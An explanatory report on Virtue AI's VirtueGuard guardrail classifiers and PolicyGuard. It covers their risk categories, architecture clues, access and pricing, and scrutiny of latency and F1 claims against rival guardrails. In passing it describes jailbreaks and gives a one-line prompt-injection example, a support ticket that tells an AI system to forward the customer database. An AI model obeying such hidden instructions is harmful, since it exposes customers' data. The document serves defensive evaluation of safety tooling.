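# VirtueGuard: Virtue AI's guardrail models for text, images, audio, video and code

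## What is VirtueGuard, and who can use it?

VirtueGuard is a family of proprietary guardrail models from the startup Virtue AI, covering text, images, video, audio and code. A guardrail model is a classifier that checks whether an AI system's inputs or outputs break a safety policy. A company with a chatbot or an AI agent runs the guardrail alongside the model that does the actual work (the main model) and uses its verdicts to decide what to let through. Virtue AI sells VirtueGuard directly and through partners. The easiest way to use it was a one-line setting on a partner's cloud service, but that option seems to be no longer available.

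### One request, two checks

The cloud company Together AI began offering VirtueGuard in July 2025. Its launch post, Together AI's *VirtueGuard* (2025), gives the sample request "Write me a phishing email that impersonates my bank". The request goes to the guardrail before the main model writes anything. VirtueGuard returns a short structured verdict with a flag set to true, two categories (non-violent crimes and privacy), a confidence score of 0.94 and a one-line explanation that mentions financial fraud and impersonation. The application then has to act on the verdict. Most applications would refuse the request, though an operator could also log it or pass it to a person.

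Now suppose the user tries again and asks for a friendly notice reminding bank customers to confirm their details. Real banks send such notices, so the input check may well let the request through. The main model then writes the email, with a deadline, a link and a threat to close the account. An output check examines the draft before the user sees it. It has more evidence than the input check had, because the finished email shows the purpose that the user hid when making the request. Output checks also catch failures that don't come from a bad request, such as a support bot answering an innocent question with another customer's address.

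Together AI's example shows VirtueGuard at the first of these points. An April 2025 article from AIM Research, *Virtue AI Raises 30 Million To Guard AI Safety Like A Hawk*, places it at the second, where it intercepts unsafe responses before they reach users. One model can do both jobs. For example, Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) says its guardrail model, Qwen3Guard, classifies both prompts and responses.

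Each check adds latency, the time between sending an item to the guardrail and receiving its verdict. If the checks run one after the other, the user waits for both.

### Counting a guardrail's mistakes

A guardrail can miss something unsafe or flag something harmless, and a single accuracy figure hides which of the two it does. Take an invented test of 100 messages, of which human reviewers have marked 20 as unsafe and 80 as safe:

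| | Guardrail flags | Guardrail passes | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Unsafe messages | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe messages | 8 | 72 | 80 |

- **Recall** is the share of unsafe items that the model flags: 16 of 20, or 0.80.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are in fact unsafe: 16 of 24, or 0.67.
- **False positive rate** is the share of safe items that the model wrongly flags: 8 of 80, or 0.10.
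- **F1 score** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × (0.67 × 0.80) / (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73. Some vendors write this as 73.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a model that does well on only one of them can't score well overall. A guardrail that flagged all 100 messages would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.20 and its F1 only 0.33.

F1 also depends on the share of unsafe items in the test. An ordinary customer-service bot might see something closer to 10 unsafe messages in every 1,000. With recall still at 0.80 and a false positive rate still at 0.10, the same guardrail would flag 8 of those 10 messages and 99 of the 990 safe ones. Its precision would drop to about 0.07 and its F1 to about 0.14. An F1 score therefore means little without the make-up of the test set, and a buyer who worries about annoying customers should look at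 the false positive rate first. Running two checks increases the number of false alarms. If each wrongly flags a tenth of safe items, and their errors are independent, about 19% of harmless exchanges will be interrupted.

### Virtue AI and its other products

Academics Bo Li, Dawn Song, Carlos Guestrin and Sanmi Koyejo founded Virtue AI. *Virtue AI*, a page by the investor Lightspeed, gives 2024 as the founding year and lists Li as chief executive, Song as a board director, Guestrin as chief scientist and Koyejo as chief responsible AI officer. In April 2025 the company announced $30 million in early-stage (seed and Series A) funding. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Walden Catalyst Ventures led the rounds, and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, also invested. The company then had about 20 people, and Li planned to have around 50 within the year, according to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M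 funding to keep AI secure*.

Virtue AI was selling three products at the time. VirtueRed does automated red-teaming, which means attacking a customer's AI system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. VirtueGuard screens content while the system runs. Accounts of the third, VirtueAgent, conflict. AIM Research describes it as a set of ready-made AI agents with safety built in, whereas Axios, which interviewed Li, describes it as guardrails for agents that customers already have. The Axios version is more likely right because it fits what the company later sold. The press release *Virtue AI introduces first end-to-end security platform for enterprise AI agents* describes the later AgentSuite as combining red-team tests, runtime guardrails and governance for other people's agents.

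The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) explains how Virtue AI's products fit together in *为什么是 Virtue AI？* ("Why Virtue AI?"), from July 2026. Red-teaming comes before launch, and VirtueGuard takes over afterwards because no test can anticipate everything users will send. The agent products deal with actions, such as an agent's attempt to open a database or run a command, which may be harmful even when the text looks innocent. The products' roles overlap somewhat, since an agent also reads and writes text that VirtueGuard could screen.

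Because of this split, the organisations on Virtue AI's customer lists do not necessarily use VirtueGuard. Together AI names Uber, Anthropic, NVIDIA and Glean as organisations that trust Virtue AI to secure their production systems, but it does not say that they use VirtueGuard. 雷峰网 describes Virtue AI's work with leading AI laboratories as security evaluation of models and agents, which is red-teaming, so those laboratories may never have used VirtueGuard in a user-facing product.

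### Release history

Virtue AI already offered VirtueGuard in April 2025, when AIM Research described a platform for text, image, video, audio and code. Together AI added one model from the family, the text model VirtueGuard-Text-Lite, on 29 July 2025. Google Cloud also added VirtueGuard to the partner models that customers can deploy themselves on Vertex AI, its platform for building AI applications. The date of that addition is unclear because the report that names VirtueGuard, C# Corner's *Google Cloud Expands Vertex AI with Self-Deployable Proprietary Models in Your VPC*, is undated.

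In late April 2026, Virtue AI announced PolicyGuard, a system for turning a customer's written rules into checks made while the AI runs. Help Net Security covered the announcement on 29 April in *Virtue AI PolicyGuard turns AI policies into enforceable runtime guardrails* (2026).

An unofficial copy of Virtue AI's home page lists PolicyGuard in the VirtueGuard family, along with TextGuard Lite (probably a newer name for VirtueGuard-Text-Lite), ImageGuard, VideoGuard, AudioGuard and CodeGuard. These product names are provisional because the copy's web address has no visible tie to the company. The range of media is better supported, since Centific, a data company that works with Virtue AI, also lists text, images, video, audio and code when describing the partnership.

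Most of the founders then left for Meta. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported on 25 June that Li, Song and Koyejo were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs, along with other members of the team. It did not name Guestrin. 雷峰网 reports that Meta was already a Virtue AI customer, and likens the deal to the team acquisitions common in Silicon Valley, where the buyer mainly wants the people. It also says that before accepting, the team considered whether the products would continue and its responsibility to existing customers, among other things.

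The arrangement was short, and on 2 October 2026 Meta confirmed that it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI. A Meta spokesperson attributed this to clashing work styles, according to *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026), published by the news site Semafor. Guardrails need regular updates because people keep inventing new jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules), so anyone about to sign a contract for VirtueGuard has good reason to ask who maintained the models over the summer and who maintains them now.

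### Ways to get access

To use VirtueGuard on Google Cloud, a customer follows the same steps as for any self-deployed partner model. The customer opens the model's entry in Model Garden, the Vertex AI catalogue, clicks a button to contact sales and fills in a form. A Google representative then completes the purchase through Google Cloud Marketplace. After that, the customer chooses the hardware and uses the web console or a few lines of Python to deploy the model to an endpoint, an address that the customer's applications can call.

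The model then runs inside the customer's own Google Cloud project and private network. This is useful for a guardrail because an input check processes every message users send, including any medical details or passwords, and many banks and hospitals would hesitate to send all of that to a young startup's servers. However, the customer has to run the model, and Google Cloud charges separately for model usage and the underlying infrastructure. Google also still labels self-deployment of partner models a preview, which means it is offered "as is" and possibly with limited support.

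Customers had much less to do to use Together AI's version. Developers who already called a language model through its service added one parameter to the request, setting `safety_model` to VirtueGuard-Text-Lite. They didn't have to deal with a separate vendor or set up a machine, and Together AI promised that the option worked with every model in its catalogue. The launch post also advertised coverage of text, images and audio, but the only VirtueGuard model in its sample code is the text one.

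By November 2026, the model's catalogue entry, Together AI's *VirtueGuard Text Lite*, carried a notice that the model was not available on the serverless API, a shared service where customers send requests and Together AI runs the hardware. It is unclear when the model stopped being available there. Together AI's *Deprecations*, which is supposed to record every model removed from serverless use, does not list VirtueGuard. Together AI offers dedicated machines, by the minute or by the month, as a fallback for models it retires from the shared service, but the VirtueGuard entry mentions neither option and lists no price.

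Together AI also removed Llama Guard 4, a guardrail model from Meta, from the same service on 25 August 2026, so it may not have singled out Virtue AI. Meta publishes the weights of Llama Guard, the learned numbers that make up the model, so customers who lose one host can run the same model elsewhere, while VirtueGuard customers have to find another licensed seller.

The other ways to use VirtueGuard are through Virtue AI itself or through software that already includes the model. According to a copy of its home page, Virtue AI offers everything from a hosted service to installation on a customer's own premises. ServiceNow, which makes workplace software, uses VirtueGuard-Text-Lite to moderate content in its AI assistant, so VirtueGuard may have screened messages from some office workers who have never heard of it.

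There appears to be no public download of any VirtueGuard model, no technical report on how Virtue AI trained them and no list price. C# Corner mentions pay-as-you-go pricing for Google's partner models but gives no rates. Virtue AI has published a different guardrail model for video, *SafeWatch-8B*, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The download is 16.2 gigabytes, and the Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use. SafeWatch-8B may share ideas with the commercial VideoGuard, but it has a different name, and its results cannot substitute for results on VirtueGuard.

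To test VirtueGuard, a researcher first needs a licence through Google, an agreement with Virtue AI or access to a product that has the model built in. By contrast, Qwen released Qwen3Guard in September 2025 with a technical report and links to the model on Hugging Face, so a researcher with suitable hardware can download it and start testing the same day.

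## What does VirtueGuard check, and how does it decide?

VirtueGuard's text model checks messages for about a dozen categories of forbidden content and reports which apply. Customers can enforce their own rules with PolicyGuard, another product in the family. Virtue AI has disclosed little about how either product makes its decisions. The best public clues are a short model card from ServiceNow and papers on comparable guardrails.

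### The risk categories

Together AI advertises 12 risk categories from the taxonomy of MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, but the company's launch post names only 11. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines MLCommons's 12 categories. Together AI's list omits two of these, sex-related crimes and defamation, and adds jailbreak prompts.

| Category | What a response must not do, under the MLCommons standard | On Together AI's list? |
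| :- | :- | :- |
| Violent crimes | Enable, encourage or endorse violence against people or animals | Yes |
| Non-violent crimes | Enable, encourage or endorse crimes such as fraud, theft or hacking | Yes |
| Sex-related crimes | Enable, encourage or endorse crimes such as trafficking, assault or harassment | No |
| Child sexual exploitation | Contain, describe or encourage the sexual abuse of under-18s | Yes |
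| Indiscriminate weapons | Help someone create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or high-yield explosive weapons | Yes |
| Suicide and self-harm | Encourage suicide, self-injury or disordered eating | Yes |
| Intellectual property | Violate someone's intellectual property rights | Yes |
| Privacy | Contain sensitive, non-public personal details, such as a home address or a password | Yes |
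| Defamation | Make a verifiably false claim that is likely to injure a living person's reputation | No |
| Hate | Demean people for their sensitive personal characteristics | Yes |
| Sexual content | Contain pornography or erotic chat | Yes |
| Specialised advice | Give financial, medical, legal or electoral advice without a disclaimer | Yes |
| Jailbreak prompts | Not an MLCommons category | Yes |

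The missing twelfth category is probably sex-related crimes. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), two of whom list Virtue AI as an affiliation, present an open guardrail model called DuoGuard in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *DuoGuard*, that model's 12 categories are Together AI's 11 plus sex-related crimes. There appears to be no public statement that VirtueGuard is based on DuoGuard, so the match is only a clue.

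Neither list includes defamation, perhaps because the text alone doesn't show whether a damaging claim about someone is false. A news or review site would need another check for defamation.

MLCommons wrote its definitions for grading an AI system's responses, and Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to judge the response, not the prompt. Some of the definitions make little sense for checking inputs. For example, the standard accepts medical advice with a disclaimer, but users don't add disclaimers to questions about painkiller doses. VirtueGuard must use another rule for such questions, and Virtue AI hasn't published it. MLCommons also lets implementers drop the specialised advice and sexual content categories where they pose no hazard. A health chatbot that used VirtueGuard would probably have to ignore specialised-advice flags on users' questions, or it might turn away the people it is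 meant to help.

### What the sample verdict reveals

In Together AI's sample, VirtueGuard put the request for a phishing email into two categories, non-violent crimes and privacy. The first fits because the MLCommons definition covers fraud and scams. The second is odd because, under the MLCommons definition, a text violates privacy if it contains sensitive personal details, and this request contains none. VirtueGuard may also count attempts to steal such details, or Together AI may have written the sample by hand as an illustration.

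The score of 0.94 is also ambiguous, since the sample gives one number for two categories. It could be the higher of two category scores or a separate judgement about the whole message. DuoGuard's output is clearer because it gives each of the 12 categories its own probability. By default, Mozilla.ai's software flags every category above 0.5 and reports the highest probability as the overall score.

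That cut-off, or threshold, determines how strict a guardrail is. A message that scores 0.6 counts as unsafe if the threshold is 0.5 but passes if it is 0.7. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed unsafe messages. Virtue AI has not disclosed VirtueGuard's thresholds or whether customers can change them. A score of 0.94 doesn't necessarily mean that 94% of messages with that score are unsafe. Someone would have to check the scores against real outcomes to establish that.

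Together AI does not say how VirtueGuard produces the explanation "Content involves financial fraud and impersonation". A classifier outputs numbers, so something else must produce the text. VirtueGuard might attach a stock phrase to each category, which would fit the 8-millisecond response time that Together AI advertises. But "impersonation" is rather specific to this request, which suggests that a model generated the sentence. A compliance team that plans to keep these explanations as evidence should ask which method VirtueGuard uses, because a model can generate a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the verdict.

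### How the text model processes a message

ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian Model Card* seems to be the only public source on the text model's architecture. It describes VirtueGuard-Text-Lite as a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that uses both global and sliding-window attention.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses attention to update its representation of each token based on other tokens. With global attention, each token can draw on every other token in the text. This helps when meaning depends on a distant passage, such as when a user defines a harmless code word for a nerve agent on page one and asks on page nine how to make it. Sliding-window attention lets each token draw only on nearby tokens, which is often enough to tell "kill the process" from "kill the neighbour".

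The sliding window requires less computation on long text. For a text of *n* tokens, global attention makes about *n*² comparisons in each layer of the network, whereas a window of *w* tokens needs only about *n* × *w*. For a 10,000-token document and a window of 128 tokens (an invented figure, since the real one is not public), a global layer makes 100 million comparisons and a sliding-window layer makes 1.28 million. If one layer in three were global, the average would be about 34 million per layer, roughly a third of the number if every layer were global. The global layers would still connect distant passages.

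The saving grows with the length of the input, which Together AI lists as up to 131,000 tokens for the model, about as long as a novel. But most chat messages are short, and a 50-token message fits inside a 128-token window, so both kinds of attention do the same work on it. The mix of attention types therefore can't explain why VirtueGuard would be fast on ordinary chat.

The model's size might explain it, but neither Virtue AI nor ServiceNow states the size. They don't disclose the training data either. The card's version field repeats the model's name, so customers can't tell from it when the model has changed. By contrast, NVIDIA's (2025) card for one of its guardrail models lists the base model (Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), the size (8.03 billion parameters) and the maximum input (about 8,000 tokens). Customers who run VirtueGuard on their own Google Cloud machines will want the same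 facts, since a model's size largely determines what hardware it needs.

### Why a one-pass classifier is fast

Many guardrails are language models that write out their verdict one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the network, and the passes can't run in parallel because each depends on the token before it. A classifier can instead process the message and score every category in a single pass.

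Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, measured the difference. Their model, GLiGuard, has 0.3 billion parameters. It takes in the names of the categories together with the message, and a small scoring network then turns the result for each category into a probability. They timed it on a single NVIDIA A100 chip against three guardrails that write their verdicts:

| Model | Parameters | Output | Latency, 64-token input | Latency, 1,024-token input |
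| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | Scores from one pass | 26 ms | 73 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | One word, yes or no | 85 ms | 314 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | Short structured text | 421 ms | 454 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | Short structured text | 426 ms | 486 ms |

Zaratiana and colleagues credit both the single pass and the small size for the speed. Their figures suggest that the single pass matters more than size on short messages. Halving the size of Qwen3Guard saved almost no time, while ShieldGemma, by far the largest model, was about five times faster than Qwen3Guard because it writes only one word. Size matters more as messages get longer, and ShieldGemma loses much of its lead at 1,024 tokens.

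VirtueGuard could benefit from the same effect without sharing GLiGuard's design. Deng and colleagues built DuoGuard by replacing the final layer of a small text-writing model so that it outputs category scores, and measured 16.47 milliseconds per input for the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Virtue AI's researchers therefore know how to build a fast one-pass guardrail. ServiceNow's description doesn't show whether VirtueGuard is one, because both models that write text and models that only classify it can mix global and sliding-window attention.

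GLiGuard's speed comes with little loss of accuracy on average. It scored an F1 of 87.7 on tests of user prompts, against 89.4 for the best of its larger rivals. It was weak on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. It scored 74.3 on that test's responses, against 94.7 for the best rival.

Zaratiana and colleagues also tested blocking a prompt whenever any harm category applied, even if the prompt passed the guardrail's general safety check. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly dangerous prompts, F1 rose from 93.4 to 97.7. On OpenAI's moderation test, which has more borderline cases, it fell from 73.0 to 69.0, and to 66.9 when signs of a jailbreak could also trigger a block. VirtueGuard's customers face the same trade-off, because each of its 12 categories could lead to harmless content being blocked. An application could, for instance, block messages flagged in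 the most serious categories and only log those flagged in the others.

### A second model at ServiceNow

Now Assist Guardian, the safety layer of ServiceNow's AI assistant, uses VirtueGuard-Text-Lite together with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to detect offensive content and prompt injection. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an AI system processes, such as a support ticket containing an instruction to forward the customer database.

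Together AI's category list does not include prompt injection. The nearest category is jailbreak prompts, which usually come from the user, and a model that spots those well may still miss injections. DuoGuard also has a jailbreak category. In tests listed by Mozilla.ai, it scored an F1 of 0.875 on WildGuardMix, a general safety test, but only 0.475 on a prompt-injection test, and it caught 47% of the attacks in another. VirtueGuard may do better, but similar results would be a good reason to add a second model.

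ServiceNow does not explain how the two models divide the work. Suppose each had the same error rates as the guardrail in the earlier example (a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10), and their errors were independent. If either could block a message, together they would catch 96% of unsafe messages but wrongly block 19% of safe ones. If both had to agree, they would catch 64% of unsafe messages and wrongly block 1% of safe ones. ServiceNow could also send only doubtful cases to gpt-oss-120b, so that most users would not have to wait for a much slower model. In practice, two models often miss the same messages, so the gain from pairing them would be smaller.

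### PolicyGuard: checking a customer's own rules

A fixed list of categories can't cover everything a company wants to forbid. An online broker, for example, may not want its chatbot to recommend particular shares, even though the MLCommons standard allows such recommendations if they carry a disclaimer. Virtue AI offers PolicyGuard to address this problem.

The broker starts by writing the rule in plain language or uploading its compliance handbook as a PDF. Virtue AI (2026) says that PolicyGuard turns documents, including web pages and JSON files, into enforceable checks within minutes, but gives no figures for how accurately it does so. Handbooks contain many exceptions ("unless a licensed adviser has approved the message"), so someone at the broker should read the extracted rules before switching them on.

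The broker can then add regulatory frameworks to its own rules. Virtue AI offers more than 30, including the EU's data protection law (GDPR), the EU AI Act and the rules of FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Chief executive Bo Li says in Computer Weekly's *Virtue AI PolicyGuard stacks custom AI guardrails with compliance frameworks* that when frameworks conflict, PolicyGuard applies the most conservative rules by default, and customers can adjust the strictness. That works when one rule is stricter than another, but it is less clear what "most conservative" means if one rule requires the broker to keep a customer's message and another requires the broker to delete it. Virtue AI also says the frameworks "ensure" compliance, which goes too far. GDPR, for instance, gives people the right to ask a company for the data it holds on them, and a content filter can't provide that data.

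Once the rules are live, PolicyGuard checks messages as they pass and explains each decision to allow or block. If the chatbot drafts "You should buy this share today", PolicyGuard should block the message and show the broker which rule it broke. A dashboard tracks violations, users and latency. Li says the checks run on a "lightweight model" with an architecture optimised for reasoning. Parts of the design are also meant to resist attacks on the guardrail, though Li gives no test results.

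Customers might discover that the chatbot will name a share if they ask what it would buy in their place. A tool called Policy Lab is supposed to close such gaps. Li told Computer Weekly that it learns from failure cases and, without full retraining, updates the "model harness", presumably the instructions and software around the model. An update could also block customers who only want to know what a share is. The broker should therefore rerun a set of harmless questions after every change, especially if Policy Lab makes the changes automatically.

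PolicyGuard also checks what AI agents do. An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as an order to buy 500 shares. PolicyGuard can apply the broker's rules to the call and the steps that led to it. Li says Virtue AI built a dedicated model to identify agents' actions and predict their intent, and trained it on generated examples of rare behaviour. It is unclear whether this is the same lightweight model that checks text.

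It is unclear whether VirtueGuard includes ActionGuard, which monitors agents' actions. CyberSecTools, a directory of security products, lists it as part of VirtueGuard, but the copy of Virtue AI's home page puts a similarly named tool in AgentSuite. A buyer who needs tool-call checks should make sure the contract names the component. There is little independent reporting on PolicyGuard. Help Net Security repeats the press release almost word for word, and the additional details in Computer Weekly come from Li.

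### Languages and media

Virtue AI gives the least evidence for its broadest claims, which are about languages and types of media. Its home page, *One Security Solution for Your Entire AI Stack*, says that the text model covers more than 100 languages. Centific, the company's data partner, says that Virtue AI's tools as a whole cover over 90. The counts may come from different dates or cover different products. Neither company lists the languages or gives results for any of them.

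The evidence for DuoGuard is better. Deng and colleagues tested it in English, French, German and Spanish on six test datasets, four of which they translated from English. The smallest version averaged an F1 of 74.9 in English and about 72 to 74 in the other languages. But its scores varied widely between tests. In German, for example, it scored 87.3 on one and 60.4 on another.

They also found that a guardrail needs training data in the languages it is meant to cover. Their starting collection was 81% English. A model trained only on the English part scored 51.3 on a French test, and adding French data raised the score to 65.2. To fill the gaps, they had a second model write new examples in each language, rewarded it for examples that the guardrail got wrong, and then trained the guardrail on those examples.

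DuoGuard's base model supports more than 29 languages, but its developers report results for only four. VirtueGuard's count of more than 100 languages could likewise be the number an underlying model can process, which is weak evidence of how well VirtueGuard detects threats in, say, Swahili. A company with many Swahili-speaking users should first test the model on real Swahili messages. Virtue AI says PolicyGuard evaluates text in its original language, which avoids errors from translating slang or insults into English.

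Virtue AI says that ImageGuard and VideoGuard flag violent, sexual and otherwise unsafe content, and that AudioGuard flags threatening or abusive speech. It says the audio and video tools also look for deepfakes and cloned voices. This is a separate problem from detecting harmful content, because a cloned voice can ask for a bank transfer in polite, ordinary language. According to the company, CodeGuard scans AI-written Python, C, C++ and Java for common security flaws and works inside code editors such as VS Code and Cursor.

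None of these four products appears to have published test results. Virtue AI and its partners give accuracy figures only for text, and don't break them down by language. ServiceNow describes VirtueGuard-Text-Lite as built specifically for text, but Together AI's catalogue calls it "multimodal" next to those text figures. That label probably describes the VirtueGuard family as a whole, so an application that accepts photos or voice messages would need a separate check for them.

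## How fast and accurate is VirtueGuard said to be, and against which rivals?

The most detailed performance figures for VirtueGuard come from Together AI's launch post of July 2025. They compare the model with the guardrails of two cloud providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, and VirtueGuard wins every comparison:

| | VirtueGuard | AWS Bedrock | Azure |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Response time | 8 ms | 400 ms or more | 400 ms or more |
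| F1 score | 89% | 76% | 81% |
| False positive rate | 0.058 | 0.235 | Not given |

Together AI gives the 400 ms as a single figure for "cloud providers", so the two rivals may differ.

### What Together AI left out

Together AI doesn't name the test set or state what share of its items were unsafe. It also doesn't say what hardware was used, how long the messages were or whether the timings include network delay. Without these details, nobody outside the two companies can repeat the comparison.

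A copy of Virtue AI's home page advertises guardrails with "sub-10 ms latency" for text, images, audio, video and code, but gives no test conditions. The claim is hard to take literally for video, since a ten-minute clip contains thousands of frames. It may apply to a single frame, or only to text. ServiceNow praises the text model's efficiency and accuracy in its model card but gives no number for either.

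The choice of categories could also have favoured VirtueGuard. According to Maxim AI's *Best AI Guardrails Platforms in 2026*, Bedrock's content filters cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. VirtueGuard's list also includes specialised advice and intellectual property. If the test contained many examples of those two, Bedrock would have missed most of them unless someone had set up extra rules. Together AI doesn't describe how it configured either rival.

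### Is VirtueGuard 50 times faster?

Together AI's claim of "50x faster" is 400 ms divided by 8 ms. The 8 ms is believable for a small model timed on the machine that runs it. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports a little over 9 ms for Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, on one NVIDIA H100 chip.

Calling a guardrail over a network adds delay. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) puts this delay at typically 30 to 90 ms for a shared hosted service, before any time in a queue. VirtueGuard's 8 ms therefore almost certainly excludes network time. The 400 ms probably includes it, because outsiders can reach the AWS and Azure guardrails only through hosted APIs. With network time added, VirtueGuard's 8 ms would become 38 to 98 ms, and its lead would shrink from 50 times to between 4 and 11 times.

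Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* has the same mismatch, but readers can allow for it because the testers disclose how they ran the tests. They timed most models on the host that served them, but timed omni-moderation, OpenAI's guardrail model, over OpenAI's API. They sent 450 prompts, one at a time, and state the type of chip they used.

Together AI's figure may still have been fair for its own customers. They were already sending requests to Together AI for the main model, so a guardrail running next to that model would have needed no extra trip. Replacing a 400 ms check with an 8 ms one would save them about 0.4 seconds, or 0.8 seconds if the input and output checks ran in sequence. But a company whose main model runs on Bedrock might get a similar benefit from Bedrock's own guardrail.

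VirtueGuard's speed lead would also be smaller against rivals that customers run themselves. Deng and colleagues measured a latency of more than 57 ms for Llama Guard 3, an older version of Meta's guardrail, on an H100. If VirtueGuard takes 8 ms on similar hardware, it is about 7 times as fast.

It is also unclear whether 8 ms is an average, a median or a best case. The choice matters a lot, as *Reflex-Guard* (2026) shows for a small guardrail on an older chip. The guardrail's main components took 38 ms in total, but overheads such as data conversion raised the average to 53 ms. The slowest 1% of requests took at least 326 ms, almost nine times the 38 ms that a vendor could truthfully advertise.

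Message length also affects speed, and VirtueGuard would surely take more than 8 ms to check the longest documents it accepts. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports another system's speed more precisely. Its timings are for one chip and inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, and they exclude application and network overhead.

### The earlier claim of 30 times

Three months before the launch on Together AI, Virtue AI advertised VirtueGuard in its funding announcement as "over 30 times faster than alternatives", without naming a rival or giving timings. Centific (2025) repeated the figure that June when it announced its partnership with Virtue AI.

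Sharad Sundararajan gives the same number in a testimonial on the copy of Virtue AI's home page, which lists him as chief executive of Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents. He says the guardrails run "30 times faster than comparable solutions we've tested". This suggests that Emergence AI ran its own test, which would make the testimonial better evidence than Centific's press release. But Sundararajan doesn't name the other products, and his figure may not be independent of Virtue AI's advertising, because it matches the advertised figure exactly.

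The funding announcement also promised "40-50% better performance". Together AI's figures show a smaller gain when the scores are compared directly, since VirtueGuard's F1 of 89 is 17% higher than AWS's 76 and 10% higher than Azure's 81. Virtue AI may instead have compared how far each product falls short of a perfect F1 of 100. VirtueGuard's shortfall of 11 points is 54% smaller than AWS's 24 and 42% smaller than Azure's 19, which roughly fits the claim, though Virtue AI may equally have used a different test.

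### What the accuracy figures imply

Together AI doesn't publish recall, but anyone can estimate it from the F1 score and the false positive rate by assuming a share of unsafe items in the test. If *p* is that share, *f* the false positive rate and *r* the recall, then:

*r* = F1 / (2 − F1) × (1 + *f* × (1 − *p*) / *p*)

If half the items were unsafe, VirtueGuard's recall would be 0.89 / 1.11 × 1.058, or about 85%. The same sum gives 76% for AWS. Other shares give quite different answers (these are calculations from Together AI's figures, not published results):

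| Assumed share of unsafe items in the test | VirtueGuard's recall | AWS Bedrock's recall |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 30% | 91% | 95% |
| 50% | 85% | 76% |
| 70% | 82% | 67% |

If fewer than about 34% of the test items were unsafe, AWS would have caught more unsafe content than VirtueGuard and lost on F1 only because of its false alarms. The share must have been at least about 27%, because below that AWS's recall would have to exceed 100%. Both thresholds assume that the F1 scores and false positive rates come from the same test. If Together AI averaged several tests, the formula doesn't apply.

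Azure's result is even harder to interpret because Together AI gives no false positive rate for it. On a test where half the items are unsafe, an F1 of 81% could mean that Azure caught 68% of the unsafe items with no false alarms, or that it caught all of them but wrongly flagged 47% of the safe items.

Now suppose that only 1% of messages are unsafe, as for the customer-service bot described earlier, and that both guardrails keep the false positive rates from the launch post and the recall from the half-unsafe case. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 would be unsafe:

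| | VirtueGuard | AWS Bedrock |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Unsafe messages caught | 85 | 76 |
| Safe messages wrongly flagged | 574 | about 2,330 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 13% | 3% |

On these numbers, VirtueGuard would raise about a quarter as many false alarms as AWS, but about seven in eight of its flags would still be wrong. An operator that blocked every flagged message would block nearly 6% of safe messages, and one that sent flags to human reviewers would have them read mostly harmless text. The assumed test mix hardly affects this result, because false alarms from the 9,900 safe messages far outnumber the correct flags.

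### A rival's test of AWS and Azure

A test by another guardrail vendor, NeuralTrust, produced very different results for AWS. In July 2026, the company tested Bedrock and Azure on 21,600 prompts in nine languages, half of them jailbreaks and half harmless. It did not test VirtueGuard.

| Jailbreak test | F1 score | Recall | False positive rate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| NeuralTrust, default setting | 0.947 | 0.920 | 0.023 |
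| AWS Bedrock, flags from low confidence up | 0.851 | 0.741 | 0.000 |
| AWS Bedrock, high-confidence flags only | 0.619 | 0.448 | 0.000 |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 0.496 | 0.330 | 0.000 |

NeuralTrust describes this as a comparison at matched false positive rates. In such a comparison, a tester adjusts each guardrail's threshold until all of them wrongly flag the same share of safe items, then compares how much unsafe content each one catches. That would be a good method because no vendor could score higher on recall just by flagging more of everything.

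NeuralTrust's own figures, however, compare models with different false positive rates. At its default setting, NeuralTrust's model wrongly flagged about 250 of the 10,800 harmless prompts, while Bedrock's reported rate of 0.000 means it wrongly flagged at most 5. Even at its strictest setting, NeuralTrust's model had a false positive rate of 0.021. Its lead of 18 percentage points over Bedrock therefore comes partly from flagging prompts more readily, but how much is unknown.

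The mismatch matters more in NeuralTrust's second test, on toxic language. Its strictest setting caught 88.6% of toxic messages and wrongly flagged 1.5% of safe ones. Bedrock caught 88.1% and wrongly flagged almost none, which many customers would prefer.

Bedrock's false positive rate was about zero in both of NeuralTrust's tests, compared with 0.235 in Together AI's. The tests measured different things. NeuralTrust set its harmless prompts in industries such as banking and airlines, where ordinary questions rarely resemble attacks, so they may have been easier to classify. Together AI's test may have contained more safe requests that sound dangerous. AWS may also have improved Bedrock in the year between the tests.

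Bedrock's rate is not always 0.235, whatever the reason. If Bedrock performed on real traffic as it did in NeuralTrust's jailbreak test, and 1% of messages were attacks, over 90% of its flags would be correct. Together AI's figures give only 3% for the same share of attacks. VirtueGuard's rate of 0.058 could vary just as much between customers.

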